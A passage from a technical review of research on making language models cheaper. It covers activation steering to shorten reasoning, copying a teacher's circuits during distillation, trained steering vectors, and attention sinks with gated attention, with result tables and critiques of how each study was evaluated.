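| QwQ-32B | Sampling | 91.1 / 3,650 | 92.1 / 3,150 | 92.5 / 3,160 |

The paper's headline result, in the first row, is an 11-point rise in accuracy under greedy decoding. In greedy decoding the model always writes its most likely next token, which tends to make small models fall into loops. Sampling, which picks among the likely tokens at random, raises the unsteered 1.5B model to 79.9%, and SEAL adds 1.7 points to that. Most of the 11-point gain therefore probably came from correcting failures caused by greedy decoding.

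The token saving shrinks less with sampling, from 30% to 26%. The vector from maths problems also works on other tasks. With greedy decoding, the saving ranges from 12% for the 32B model on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, to 50% for the 1.5B model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. But when the 32B model uses sampling, the word penalty saves as many tokens as SEAL and scores only 0.4 points lower.

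### Too much strength

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Manifold Steering*, found that the saving doesn't keep growing with strength. They took questions on which all five of a model's answers ran past 16,000 tokens, and others on which all five stayed under 1,000, and computed a unit vector *r* from the difference. Instead of adding the vector, they removed that direction from every activation:

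*h*′ = *h* − α × *r* (*r* · *h*).

On a 7B model, the token count fell as the steering strength α rose, then levelled off. Above α = 1.5, the count climbed almost back to its starting level and the model broke down. For example, when asked what power of 4 equals 8, it wrote a 1 and then kept adding zeros without stopping.

Huang and colleagues attribute the problem to noise in the steering vector *r*. Activations vary mostly along a few directions, with ten accounting for over 70% of the variance, so they project *r* onto those few directions and discard the rest. With the cleaned vector, they report that models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 use up to 71% fewer tokens with equal or better accuracy on four maths benchmarks. They also report consistent savings on programming and science questions. The best case, a 71% cut, is a saving factor of 3.4.

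Some of the noise may come from how they built the vector. They recorded the activation for long answers at the end of the full response, and for short answers at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. The difference therefore mixes verbosity with position in the text, and presumably with difficulty, since the long-answer questions were probably harder.

### Choosing where to steer

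SEAL's labels are also less reliable than they look. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 541 places where keywords had flagged a reflection or a change of method, by having the model continue ten times from just before each one. The behaviour never recurred at 54% of them, and it recurred in at least eight of the ten runs at only 36 (6.7%).

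They built a vector from those 36 places alone and removed directions that encode the topic of the question. On MATH-500, the 1.5B distilled model scored 60.8% unsteered, 73.4% with SEAL and 78.4% with the new vector. Its average response was 1,547 words unsteered, 1,103 with SEAL and 1,008 with the new vector. The choice of places matters, because vectors built from 36 random places did no better than SEAL. The new vector also improved on the unsteered scores of two other 1.5B models with the same architecture, by 15.4 and 8.6 points.

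These results are probably inflated, for two reasons. Zhuang and colleagues chose the eight-in-ten threshold by its accuracy on MATH-500, the same set they report results on. They also used greedy decoding and stopped every answer at 4,096 tokens, so part of the gain comes from answers that now finish within the limit.

### Flow matching

SEAL adds the same vector regardless of the activation. This moves the average of the verbose activations towards the average of the concise ones but doesn't account for how each group is spread. *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (Li, Bergner and colleagues, 2026) introduces FlowSteer, which replaces the vector with a small network that moves each activation along its own path.

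Training pairs an activation *x*₀ from a verbose step with an activation *x*₁ from a concise one, picks a point between them,

*x*ₜ = *t* × *x*₁ + (1 − *t*) × *x*₀, with *t* between 0 and 1,

and teaches the network to output the difference *x*₁ − *x*₀ at that point. While the language model writes, the software starts from the current activation and follows the network's output from *t* = 0 to *t* = 1, at the same layer and the same blank lines as SEAL. A few activations are far larger than the rest, and when Li and colleagues trained without measures to limit their influence, accuracy fell below 2% on every benchmark. Training takes less than a day on one chip, even for a 32B model.

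The table averages five benchmarks: MATH-500, GSM8K, LiveCodeBench and two American maths contests, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. Cells give accuracy, then tokens.

| Method | R1-distilled, 1.5B | R1-distilled, 7B | QwQ-32B | Seconds per answer, QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 44.2 / 6,936 | 68.5 / 5,327 | 81.4 / 5,446 | 197 |
| Instruction to be brief | 48.1 / 6,625 | 68.3 / 4,942 | 84.2 / 4,943 | 178 |
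| Word penalty | 46.3 / 6,590 | 67.4 / 5,118 | 82.6 / 5,161 | 188 |
| AlphaOne | 52.8 / 4,329 | 71.2 / 4,523 | 80.1 / 4,079 | 148 |
| SEAL | 56.5 / 5,341 | 73.1 / 4,605 | 82.4 / 5,072 | 185 |
| FlowSteer | 58.0 / 5,083 | 74.5 / 4,181 | 87.1 / 4,922 | 190 |

FlowSteer has the best accuracy at every model size. Much of its token saving comes from wrong answers. On MATH-500, it cut the 1.5B model's average token count by 39% over all answers but by 18% over correct ones. These results again come from single runs with greedy decoding, and Li and colleagues report SEAL and FlowSteer at the best steering strength they found.

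### Against plain alternatives

At 32B, instructing the model to be brief saves as many tokens as FlowSteer and takes less time per answer, because FlowSteer's extra network slows generation by about 6%. FlowSteer's accuracy is 2.9 points higher, but 2.3 of those points come from four extra correct answers on the two contests, which have only 30 and 40 questions. On the 1.5B model, the instruction has much less effect. Zhuang and colleagues argue that reflection is hard to reduce by prompting. Yet when they added "use less reflection" to the prompt, responses shrank by 28%, about as much as with SEAL, and accuracy was 6 points lower than with SEAL.

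Simply cutting answers off at a token limit works badly. When Zhuang and colleagues stopped answers at 1,024 tokens, the unsteered 1.5B model got 18.2% right and the steered one 50.4%, so steering makes far better use of a small budget. *Don't Overthink It* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of efficient reasoning, describes a better kind of budget, which reserves some tokens for the answer and ends the reasoning when the rest run out. The closest method in the table is AlphaOne, which forces the model out of its reasoning phase at a chosen point. At 32B it cuts time per answer by a quarter (a saving factor of 1.33, against 1.03 for FlowSteer) and loses 1.3 points of accuracy. An operator who mainly wants to save compute would pick AlphaOne here.

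Yue and colleagues describe a reinforcement-learning method that gives a correct answer a larger reward the earlier the model stops reasoning. Li and colleagues leave such methods out of their comparison, arguing that training changes the weights while steering does not, and that the two could be combined. Huang and colleagues leave them out for similar reasons. A comparison of steering with this kind of training is the most important missing test. Steering needs much less compute to set up, but a developer with its own model pays for training once and spreads the cost over every later answer.

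Several commercial developers let customers choose how much a model reasons before it answers. The steering comparisons by Chen, Li and Zhuang and their colleagues don't include such a setting, and the distilled R1 models and QwQ-32B came without one, so it is unknown whether a steering vector saves anything on a model already trained to work at low effort.

### Harder problems and lost checks

Shortening a model's reasoning is least likely to reduce accuracy on easy questions. Sheng and colleagues cut the reasoning on the easiest MATH-500 problems and on general-knowledge questions without losing accuracy, but in general accuracy fell as they shortened the reasoning. Lengthening it helped on hard problems, raising a 14B model's score on AIME 2024 from 61.3% to 67.1%. SEAL lost a little accuracy on the harder MATH-500 problems, where it cut QwQ-32B-Preview's tokens by 17% and its accuracy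 fell from 86.6% to 85.5%. Sheng and colleagues can predict the length of the reasoning before the model writes any of it, so an operator could steer the model only on questions that look easy.

A vector that suppresses reflection also suppresses useful checks. Chen and colleagues found that the steering strength that left the least reflection did not always give the best accuracy. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) explains that a fixed push away from overthinking has no target at which to stop, so it can cause underthinking. Average accuracy can hide this, because the answers that steering rescues from loops may outnumber those it spoils. The damage could be worse in long programming or research tasks, where an unchecked error affects later steps, but these benchmarks are mostly short, self-contained problems.

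### Above 30 billion weights

The largest models in these steering experiments have 32 billion weights. Venhoff and colleagues counted backtracking in a 70-billion-weight model but steered none above 14 billion. Full-size DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them per token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so adding a steering vector would also change the input that selects the experts. These experiments can't measure that effect because they used dense models.

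Steering cuts a smaller share of tokens from larger models. Averaged over the five benchmarks, FlowSteer cut tokens by 27% on the 1.5B model, 22% on the 7B and 10% on the 32B, while SEAL cut them by 23%, 14% and 7%. Larger models may get stuck in loops less often, which leaves less to remove. But the 32B model was also trained differently from the two smaller ones, so the experiments can't separate the effects of size and training.

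## Distilling a skill by copying the teacher's circuit

Another way to save compute is to use a smaller model. A 3-billion-weight Llama needs less than half the memory and arithmetic of the 8-billion-weight one, but it is worse at most tasks. The usual way to narrow the gap is distillation, which trains the smaller model (the student) on a larger model's (the teacher's) text or on the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. Either way, the student gets the teacher's outputs and has to find its own method of producing them.

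In *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) tried to pass on the teacher's method as well. They started from a circuit in the teacher and added a term to the training loss that pushes certain attention heads in the student to represent inputs the way the teacher's heads do.

### Finding and matching the heads

They chose two tasks that other researchers had already studied by examining models' internals. In entity tracking, the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. In the theory-of-mind task, it reads a short story in which one character may not see what another does, then answers a question about what that character believes.

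The teachers were 8B Llama 3 models with extra training. For entity tracking, the extra training used GOAT, a public set of arithmetic problems, because earlier work had found that arithmetic training sharpens the entity-tracking circuit. For theory of mind, it used Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers.

To find the entity-tracking circuit, Wadhwa and colleagues worked back from the last token, much as Wang and colleagues did in GPT-2 small. To find the theory-of-mind circuit, they used patching with mean ablation and kept the heads that mattered most. The entity-tracking circuit scored 0.81 with all heads outside it ablated, compared with 0.85 for the whole teacher.

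The student has fewer layers and heads than the teacher, so there is no obvious partner for each head. Wadhwa and colleagues pair heads by the size of their ablation effect. Let *P*ₛ be the student's performance on the task, and *P*ₛ(−*s*) and *P*ₜ(−*t*) the performance of student and teacher after losing heads *s* and *t*. The effects are

Δ(*s*) = *P*ₛ − *P*ₛ(−*s*) and Δ(*t*) = *P*ₛ − *P*ₜ(−*t*),

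and each student head gets the teacher head for which |Δ(*s*) − Δ(*t*)| is smallest.

### The similarity loss

The outputs of two heads can differ in length and in what each number stands for, so comparing them entry by entry makes no sense. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares how the two heads group the same inputs.

Take a batch of *m* prompts. The student head's outputs at the last token form a matrix X with one row per prompt, and the teacher head's outputs form Y. Multiplying each matrix by its own transpose gives K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, two *m* × *m* tables of how similar the head's output on one prompt is to its output on another. Then

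HSIC(K, L) = tr(K H L H) / (*m* − 1)²

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L)).

H is a matrix that subtracts the averages, and tr adds up the diagonal. HSIC (the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion) therefore multiplies the two centered tables entry by entry and sums the products. The division puts the result between 0 and 1. If the teacher's head responds similarly to prompts 1 and 2 and differently to prompt 3, a student head that does the same scores high, even if its numbers are very different from the teacher's.

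The full training loss is

L = task loss + λ × Σ (1 − CKA), summed over the matched pairs of heads,

with λ = 0.5. The task loss is the ordinary one, which rewards the student for giving the teacher's answer. Training changes only the student's circuit heads, 11 to 15% of the total, and freezes everything else. Grouped-query attention blurs this slightly, because other heads share the circuit heads' key and value weights.

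### Results on two tasks

The table shows the accuracy of the whole model. In the four rows that use the similarity loss and the row marked "circuit heads only", only the circuit heads are trained.

| Training | Entity tracking, 1B | Entity tracking, 3B | Theory of mind, 1B | Theory of mind, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Teacher's answers, all weights | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
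| Teacher's probabilities, all weights | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Teacher's answers, circuit heads only | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Answers + similarity, random pairs | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Answers + similarity, whole layers | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Answers + similarity, matched heads | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Similarity alone, matched heads | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
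| Teacher's own public dataset, no teacher | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 8B teacher | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

On entity tracking, the 3B student starts 13 points behind its teacher. Ordinary distillation recovers 6 of them and circuit distillation 10. On theory of mind, the student starts 18 points behind, and ordinary distillation recovers 5 and circuit distillation 7. Pairing heads at random leaves the student worse than it was before training. Aligning the attention output of whole layers, which needs no matching of heads, recovers most of what circuit distillation does. For the 3B student, matching heads adds three points to that on entity tracking and two on theory of mind.

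Those margins are small. Wadhwa and colleagues compared the models' answers to the same questions and found that the advantage over whole-layer alignment was statistically significant in three of the four cases, but not for the 3B student on theory of mind (p = 0.19). Their test accounts for chance variation in the choice of questions but not between training runs, and the paper gives only one accuracy per setting. Some of its figures also differ by a point or two between the main results and the appendix, which is about the size of the advantage.

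The second-last row of the table shows a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the method. Wadhwa and colleagues also trained the students directly on the public data that had made the teachers good at these tasks. With no teacher, circuit or matching, the 3B student reached 0.83 and 0.66, within a point of circuit distillation. Circuit distillation was clearly better only for the 1B student on theory of mind. Meta's instruction-tuned 3B model, which anyone can download, scored 0.69 on that task. The experiments are decent evidence that a mechanism can pass from one model to another, but on these tasks there was an easier way to get the skill.

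Wadhwa and colleagues also claim that their method trains more efficiently, citing a plot of the 3B student's training loss on entity tracking. After 1,500 steps, the part of the loss that measures wrong answers was nearly half what it was without the similarity term. But circuit distillation needs the teacher's activations for each batch, and before training starts someone has to find the circuit and ablate the candidate heads in both models. The first stage of the circuit search takes 35 minutes for a 1B model on one A100 chip. This extra work doesn't take much compute, but Wadhwa and colleagues give no total, so the faster convergence doesn't establish that the method uses less compute overall.

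### What ordinary distillation does to circuits

Students that train only on outputs also end up with some of their teacher's circuits. Haskins and Adams (*Distilled Circuits*, 2025) compared GPT-2 small with DistilGPT-2, a student with 6 layers instead of 12. In the main task, the models had to continue a count that runs through short phrases, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." They found the circuit in each model by ablation and worked out what each head does from where it attends.

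Like the teacher, the student had heads that detect the numbers, move them to the last token and find the next one. One of its MLP layers did the work of two of the teacher's, and it had no equivalent of a teacher head that detects repeated items. The student also depended far more on each head it kept. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right number disappears when Haskins and Adams ablate a given head.

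| Job of the head | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting numbers | 33% | 88% |
| Moving numbers to the last token | 42% | 73% |
| Finding the next number | 35% | 78% |

Haskins and Adams attribute this to the student's small size, which leaves it no room for backup heads. They found the same pattern in a larger pair, Llama 3.1 8B and Minitron 4B, a student that Nvidia made from the Llama model. In that pair, ablating a component did on average 2.6 times as much damage to the student as to the teacher, compared with 4 times in the GPT-2 pair.

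Some circuits don't survive distillation. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, examined the same GPT-2 pair on the two tasks from their pruning study. When completing a span of years, DistilGPT-2 got 87.3% right against the teacher's 94.0%. The head that compares the years had moved from layer 9 in the teacher to layer 4 in the student, with its attention pattern nearly unchanged (correlation 0.945). When choosing between Mary and John, the student got 35.2% right, well below chance, against the teacher's 94.8%. Nineteen of the circuit's heads are in layers that the student doesn't have, and nothing in the remaining layers had replaced the Name Movers. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that the student may favor the name that occurs twice, but they did not test this.

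Both studies compare the student only with its teacher. A six-layer model trained without a teacher might fail at the names task in the same way, so the failure may come from having fewer layers rather than from distillation.

Haskins and Adams also propose a single score for how much of the teacher's computation a student has kept. They match each teacher component *t* to the student component *s* with the most similar activations, and compute

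A = average over the matched pairs of similarity(*t*, *s*) × (1 − |influence(*t*) − influence(*s*)|),

where influence is the damage from ablating the component as a share of the largest damage in that model. On the names task, GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 score 0.92 out of 1, even though the student prefers the wrong name on average. A high score is therefore compatible with the loss of the skill.

### Does an equal effect mean an equal function?

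The ablation figures for DistilGPT-2 suggest that the matching rule in circuit distillation can pair the wrong heads, because student and teacher heads with the same job have very different effects when ablated. Matching these heads by the size of the drop would pair all three student heads (73, 78 and 88%) with the teacher's number-moving head, whose 42% is the closest. Two of the three matches would be wrong. Wadhwa and colleagues used different models and measured accuracy, so their error rate could be lower, but the bias should run in the same direction. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that larger GPT-2 models compensate strongly when their main induction heads are ablated. This would make the same function look less important in the teacher, which is the larger model.

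The published formula also oddly uses the student's baseline *P*ₛ in both effects. The baseline cancels, so the rule minimizes |*P*ₜ(−*t*) − *P*ₛ(−*s*)|. This pairs heads whose removal leaves the two models performing equally well, rather than heads whose removal lowers performance by the same amount. With a teacher baseline of 0.85 and a student baseline of 0.72, a student head that does nothing for the task would be paired with a teacher head whose removal lowers performance by 13 points. If no teacher head has that large an effect, nearly every student head would be paired with the single most important one. That can't have happened, since Wadhwa and colleagues report a rank correlation across 34 pairs, which requires several different teacher heads. Perhaps their code differs from the formula.

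That correlation is the best evidence on the question. Wadhwa and colleagues measured how strongly each head affects the right answer in the 1B student and in the teacher. Before training, the rank correlation across the 34 matched pairs was only 0.18, about one standard error from zero. Matched heads were also hardly more alike (a CKA of 0.37) than unmatched pairs (0.30 to 0.35). Circuit distillation raised the correlation to 0.55 and the CKA to 0.71, while training on answers alone raised them to 0.27 and 0.41. The three student heads they examined most closely also put 56% of their attention on the correct object, up from 37%.

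So the training seems to have created most of the correspondence, and the matching rule mainly decided which student head would take on which job. That can still be useful, and the harm from random pairs suggests that the assignment matters. But Wadhwa and colleagues make a stronger claim when they describe the rule as finding "functionally analogous" heads, though they also call the rule heuristic.

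Matching heads by their attention patterns may be no better. Faumi and Sumanathilaka searched DistilGPT-2 for heads that resembled the teacher's Name Movers. Some had attention patterns that correlated with the teacher's at up to 0.78, but none of them attended to the right name. *KDFP* (2026), which proposes another distillation method, leaves out attention heads because they are so hard to pair when the student is already trained.

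CKA is also an imperfect target. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, 2024) optimized similarity measures directly and found that a high score doesn't guarantee that the representation contains the information the task needs. This was especially true of CKA, which gives most weight to the directions that vary most. In the GPT-2 pair, corresponding layers had an average CKA of 0.92, but the student had no working names circuit. In the experiments by Wadhwa and colleagues, using the similarity loss without the task loss raised the 3B student's score by one point on entity tracking and lowered it by three on theory of mind.

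### Three conditions, and a method without matching

Wadhwa and colleagues set three conditions for using circuit distillation:

- The engineer has white-box access to the teacher.
- Someone has already found a circuit that plausibly contributes to the skill.
- The student can already do the task a little, because otherwise ablating its heads has no effect to match.

The first rules out closed models, which limits what a rival state could copy. The second is the most restrictive in practice, because researchers have mapped few circuits. The third limits the method to strengthening a skill that the student already has.

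*Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) removed the need to match heads. The task was to assign diagnosis codes from a list of 5,651 to hospital discharge summaries. The teacher, Qwen3-14B, writes a code one character at a time, so each decision is the choice of one token. Ablating 8 of its 1,600 heads removed 62% of its preference for a code's first letter. Copying the same heads' outputs into a run on another patient's summary restored 67% of that preference.

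Saha Roy then trained two students, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, on the teacher's written reasoning plus an attention loss. The software averages the attention of each model's 40 most influential heads, weighted by influence, and adds it up over stretches of text, such as one line of the code list. The loss penalizes the student when its attention falls on different stretches than the teacher's at the points where the teacher makes a decision. Because each model's heads are pooled, student heads don't have to be matched to teacher heads.

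Saha Roy detected no improvement in the students' task performance from the attention loss. On a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed codes against wrong ones, Qwen3-4B reached 0.149 with the attention loss and 0.143 without it, while SmolLM3-3B reached 0.046 with it and 0.055 without it. Keeping the weights in 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision during training helped far more, raising Qwen3-4B's score without the attention loss to 0.187. On-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher's probabilities correct it, reached 0.179 in a single 16-bit run. None of the students did well, since the search program that shortlisted the codes would have scored 0.217 by itself.

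The attention loss made the model's decisions easier to trace. For choices between similar codes, transplanting SmolLM3-3B's own top 40 heads into another patient's summary restored 42% of the decision before training, 48% after ordinary distillation and 77% with the attention loss. An auditor who wants to know why the model chose a code therefore has fewer heads to examine. Saha Roy presents this as the purpose of the method and claims no gain on the task. The method also trains more slowly than ordinary distillation, so it does not save compute.

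### Trained vectors as carriers of a skill

Steering vectors, which are much smaller than a circuit, can also hold at least part of a skill. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) added one steering vector after each layer of a model and left all the weights frozen. Unlike the averaged vectors that shorten reasoning, these start at zero and are trained by reinforcement learning on maths problems whose answers a program can check.

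The figures are average scores on six maths benchmarks, in percent.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, sampling | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Before training, greedy decoding | 24.8 | 21.5 |
| Trained vectors, sampling | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| Full training of all weights, sampling | 43.8 | 26.4 |

For Llama, the vectors total 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, or about 260 KB, compared with 16 GB for the model. They do nearly as well as changing all 8 billion weights. But most of Llama's gain comes from comparing against a weak baseline. The untrained model already scores 21.5% with greedy decoding, and the vectors add 4 points to that.

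Sinii and colleagues then trained a vector at one layer at a time to find out what each one does. In Qwen, the last-layer vector mostly makes the model begin its answer with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt, with no vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of that vector's gain. The vector one layer earlier works mainly through the MLP and favors words that describe a procedure, such as "calculations" over "solution". The gain from adding one word suggests that the model had the ability to solve the problems before the training, which fits the common view that steering vectors amplify what a model can already do.

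The vectors save storage more than training compute, because the model still writes 128 × 16 = 2,048 answers for each training step. They also transfer unreliably between versions of the same model. Sinii and colleagues tested this and measured the gain as a share of what the recipient gets from its own vectors. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct got 74% from the base model's vectors, while the base model got 28% from the Instruct model's. Qwen2.5-7B Instruct became worse with vectors from the maths version (−34%). Both models in each pair have the same number of layers and the same width. A large teacher's vectors don't fit a student with a narrower residual stream, so they can't replace distillation from a large model to a small one.

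### Compared with distillation from outputs

Distillation from outputs applies much more widely. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, a general-purpose model, by removing layers from Llama 3.1 8B and training the rest on the larger model's probabilities over 94 billion tokens. In the tests by Haskins and Adams, Minitron's outputs favored the right answer slightly more strongly than its teacher's on number sequences and less strongly on factual questions. According to *RAPID* (2026), Google used distillation in pretraining all the Gemma 3 models. The R1-distilled models in the pruning and steering experiments were also trained on a larger model's outputs.

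| What the student copies | What the engineer needs | What it has achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text | The text | Broad reasoning ability, in the models distilled from R1 |
| Teacher's probabilities | Probabilities for each token | General-purpose models, such as Minitron 4B |
| Teacher's circuit | Activations of both models, a known circuit | A few points on two narrow tasks, with 1B and 3B students |
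| Where the teacher's heads look | Activations of both models | Decisions that are easier to trace, with no gain in skill |
| Trained vectors | The recipient's weights, no teacher | Most of the gain from full training in maths, within one model family |

Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that standard distillation remains the right tool for making a generally capable small model, and say their method could add a specific skill afterwards. A broad ability such as predicting ordinary text may use most of the teacher, leaving no small circuit to copy.

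Other recent work on copying internal states mostly aligns layers rather than heads. *RAPID* maps teacher layers to student layers. *Beyond Output Matching* (2026) adds a CKA term for selected layers to ordinary output matching, to help models that run at low numerical precision. *Latent-MOPD* (2026) distils the internal states of several teachers into one student and finds that CKA alone can't determine which layers to copy. Like matching heads, aligning layers needs white-box access, but it doesn't need a known circuit. In experiments by Wadhwa and colleagues, it came within two or three points of matching heads for the 3B student.

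The largest teacher in either head-level experiment had 14 billion weights. Neither experiment gave output distillation the same total compute as circuit copying, including the compute used to find the circuit, so there is no measurement of how much compute circuit copying saves.

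## Turning a finding about attention into a new architecture

The techniques covered so far change a trained model or copy something out of it. A finding about how models work can also change the design of the next model. Two such findings, the attention sink and the induction head, are old enough to judge by their effect on later designs. Several large models now have a built-in remedy for the attention sink. The induction head helped researchers design Hungry Hungry Hippos and Hyena, two alternatives to the transformer that have not replaced it.

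### Why the first token gets so much attention

A head's attention proportions always sum to one, so when no earlier token is relevant, the attention still has to go somewhere. In most trained models it goes to the first token. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, measured this in a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion weights. On average, 46.7% of the attention went to the first token, and in one layer 83% did.

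A token like this is an attention sink. If its value vector is small, a head that attends to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream, so attending to the sink effectively turns the head off. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) calls this a null operation and notes that the interpretation is older than the term "attention sink". It also explains why cache methods such as RazorAttention always keep the first few tokens. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports that perplexity rises by orders of magnitude without them.

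The first token takes this role because it can attend only to itself. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the process in Llama 3.1 8B. Every later token receives an average of several value vectors, and averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter one. The first layer's attention output has an average length of 0.87 at the first token and 0.59 at the 65th. The MLPs in the first two layers amplify this difference.

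### Very large activations

The amplified token has a few very large numbers in its vector. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found that one or two early MLP blocks write these numbers into the residual stream. Each block only adds to the stream, so the numbers stay there until a late block cancels them by adding the same numbers with the opposite sign. In the seven Llama and Qwen models examined, over 98% of the vocabulary produced such activations when placed first in the text, so the cause is the token's position, not the word itself.

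Large activations help to create sinks because the model rescales every vector *h* before each block:

norm(*h*) = √*d* × *h* / ‖*h*‖,

where *d* is the number of entries and ‖*h*‖ the length of the vector. Suppose *d* is 4,096, one entry is 1,000 and the rest are around 1. After rescaling, the large entry is about 64 and the others are about 0.06. Whatever word stands first, its vector now looks nearly the same to every head, which makes it an easy target for their queries.

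Large activations also cause problems for low-precision arithmetic, which saves memory by storing each number in fewer bits. Eight bits can represent 256 values. If those values have to cover −1,053 to 1,053, they are 8.3 apart, and everything between −4 and 4 rounds to zero. If the largest activation is 94, they are 0.74 apart. Engineers have workarounds, such as using a separate scale for each token or more bits for the outliers.

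The evidence that sinks harm performance on long inputs is weaker. Qiu and colleagues compared a model with sinks to one without on the RULER long-context tests. At 32,000 tokens, a length both were trained for, the model without sinks scored 79.8 and the other 79.5. They then extended both models to 128,000 tokens with YaRN, a method that rescales the model's position information. The model without sinks scored 58.8 and the other 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suggest that sinks adapt badly when the position information changes, but they say they have no rigorous explanation.

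### Gated attention

The model without sinks had a gate on each attention head, which works as follows:

1. The head computes its usual output *y*, a weighted sum of values with 128 entries.
2. The gate multiplies the current token's vector *x* by a learned matrix W and applies the sigmoid function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which gives 128 numbers between 0 and 1.
3. The head multiplies the two entry by entry: *y*′ = *y* × σ(*x*W).
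4. The output matrix writes *y*′ into the residual stream as before.

If the gate's numbers are close to zero, the head adds almost nothing, so it no longer needs a sink. Qiu and colleagues tried gates in five places and found that this position, just after the weighted sum, worked best. The table shows some of their variants, each trained on 400 billion tokens.

| Gate | Attention on first token | Largest activation, averaged over layers | Perplexity | MMLU |
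|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 | 58.8 |
| 128 numbers per head | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 | 60.8 |
| One number per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.79 | 60.1 |
| Same numbers for all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 | 60.1 |
| On the values, before the sum | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 | 59.2 |
| 128 numbers, none below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 | 60.1 |

Removing the sink does not seem to account for all of the improvement in quality. The gate in the last row can't close, so it leaves the sink almost untouched, but it still achieves nearly half of the best gate's improvement in perplexity. Qiu and colleagues attribute the rest of the improvement to non-linearity. In an ordinary head, the value matrix and the output matrix are two linear steps, which together can do no more than one. A gate between them lets the head compute more complicated functions. A gate placed after both matrices hardly helped, which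 fits this explanation.

The gate also made training more stable. At a high learning rate, a 48-layer model without it failed to train, while the gated version reached the best perplexity in that series.

### Later tests of the gate

Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion weights from scratch, changing one part of the design or training at a time.

| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
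|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Gate that depends on the current token | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Gate with fixed values | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| No training loss on the first 1,024 positions | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Sinks and large activations can therefore occur separately. The extra normalization removed most of the large activations and left the sinks, and the change to the training loss did the reverse. An engineer who only wants easier low-precision arithmetic may not need a gate. The fixed gate left the sinks in place, which supports the idea that a sink is an input-dependent off switch.

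Peng and colleagues also object that the gate needs more memory, because it is an additional layer whose activations the chip must store during training. They show this in a plot without giving a number. Qiu and colleagues report that the gate slows the model by less than 2%, but that figure doesn't measure memory use.

The other objection is that the benefit may shrink with more training. Peng and colleagues compared a gated model with an ungated model of about 1.4 billion weights, to which they had added as many weights elsewhere as the gate uses. After 20 billion tokens, the gated model was about 2 points better on average over six benchmarks. After 100 billion tokens, both averaged 61.6.

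They also tested a design that strengthens the sink. It reserves 16 of the 2,048 entries in each vector for the first token and sets them to zero for all other tokens. This design adds no weights and matched the gate at 20 billion tokens, so the gain doesn't require removing sinks. At 100 billion tokens, only one of five variants had a higher final average than the ungated model, by 0.3 points in a single run. This doesn't support Peng and colleagues' claim that their methods still beat the ungated model at that point.

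The gate's benefit may not disappear completely. When Qiu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-weight model on 3.5 trillion tokens, the gate lowered perplexity only from 6.18 to 6.13 but improved scores on all six benchmarks. Rizwan and colleagues failed to reproduce the gate's effect on sinks in models of about one million weights, but they don't claim that results from such small models apply to large ones.

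### Models that use it

The conference version of *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* states that Alibaba's Qwen3-Next models use the most effective gate. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) reports that Alibaba kept gated attention from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8. It also reports that a preview of Qwen4 moves to a new sparse attention mechanism. Rizwan and colleagues report that Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion weights, has the gate in 24 of its 93 layers.

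OpenAI's gpt-oss does something similar by another route. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) explains that each head has a learned "sink" score *b*, which competes with the real tokens for attention but has no value to pass on. If Z is the sum of e^*s* over the scores *s* of the real tokens, each token's share of attention becomes its ordinary share multiplied by

Z / (Z + e^*b*).

If e^*b* is nine times Z, 90% of the head's attention adds nothing to its output. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this scaling factor is a sigmoid gate. It is a single number per head, computed from the head's own scores, while Alibaba's gate uses a separate learned matrix.

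### A better model or a cheaper one

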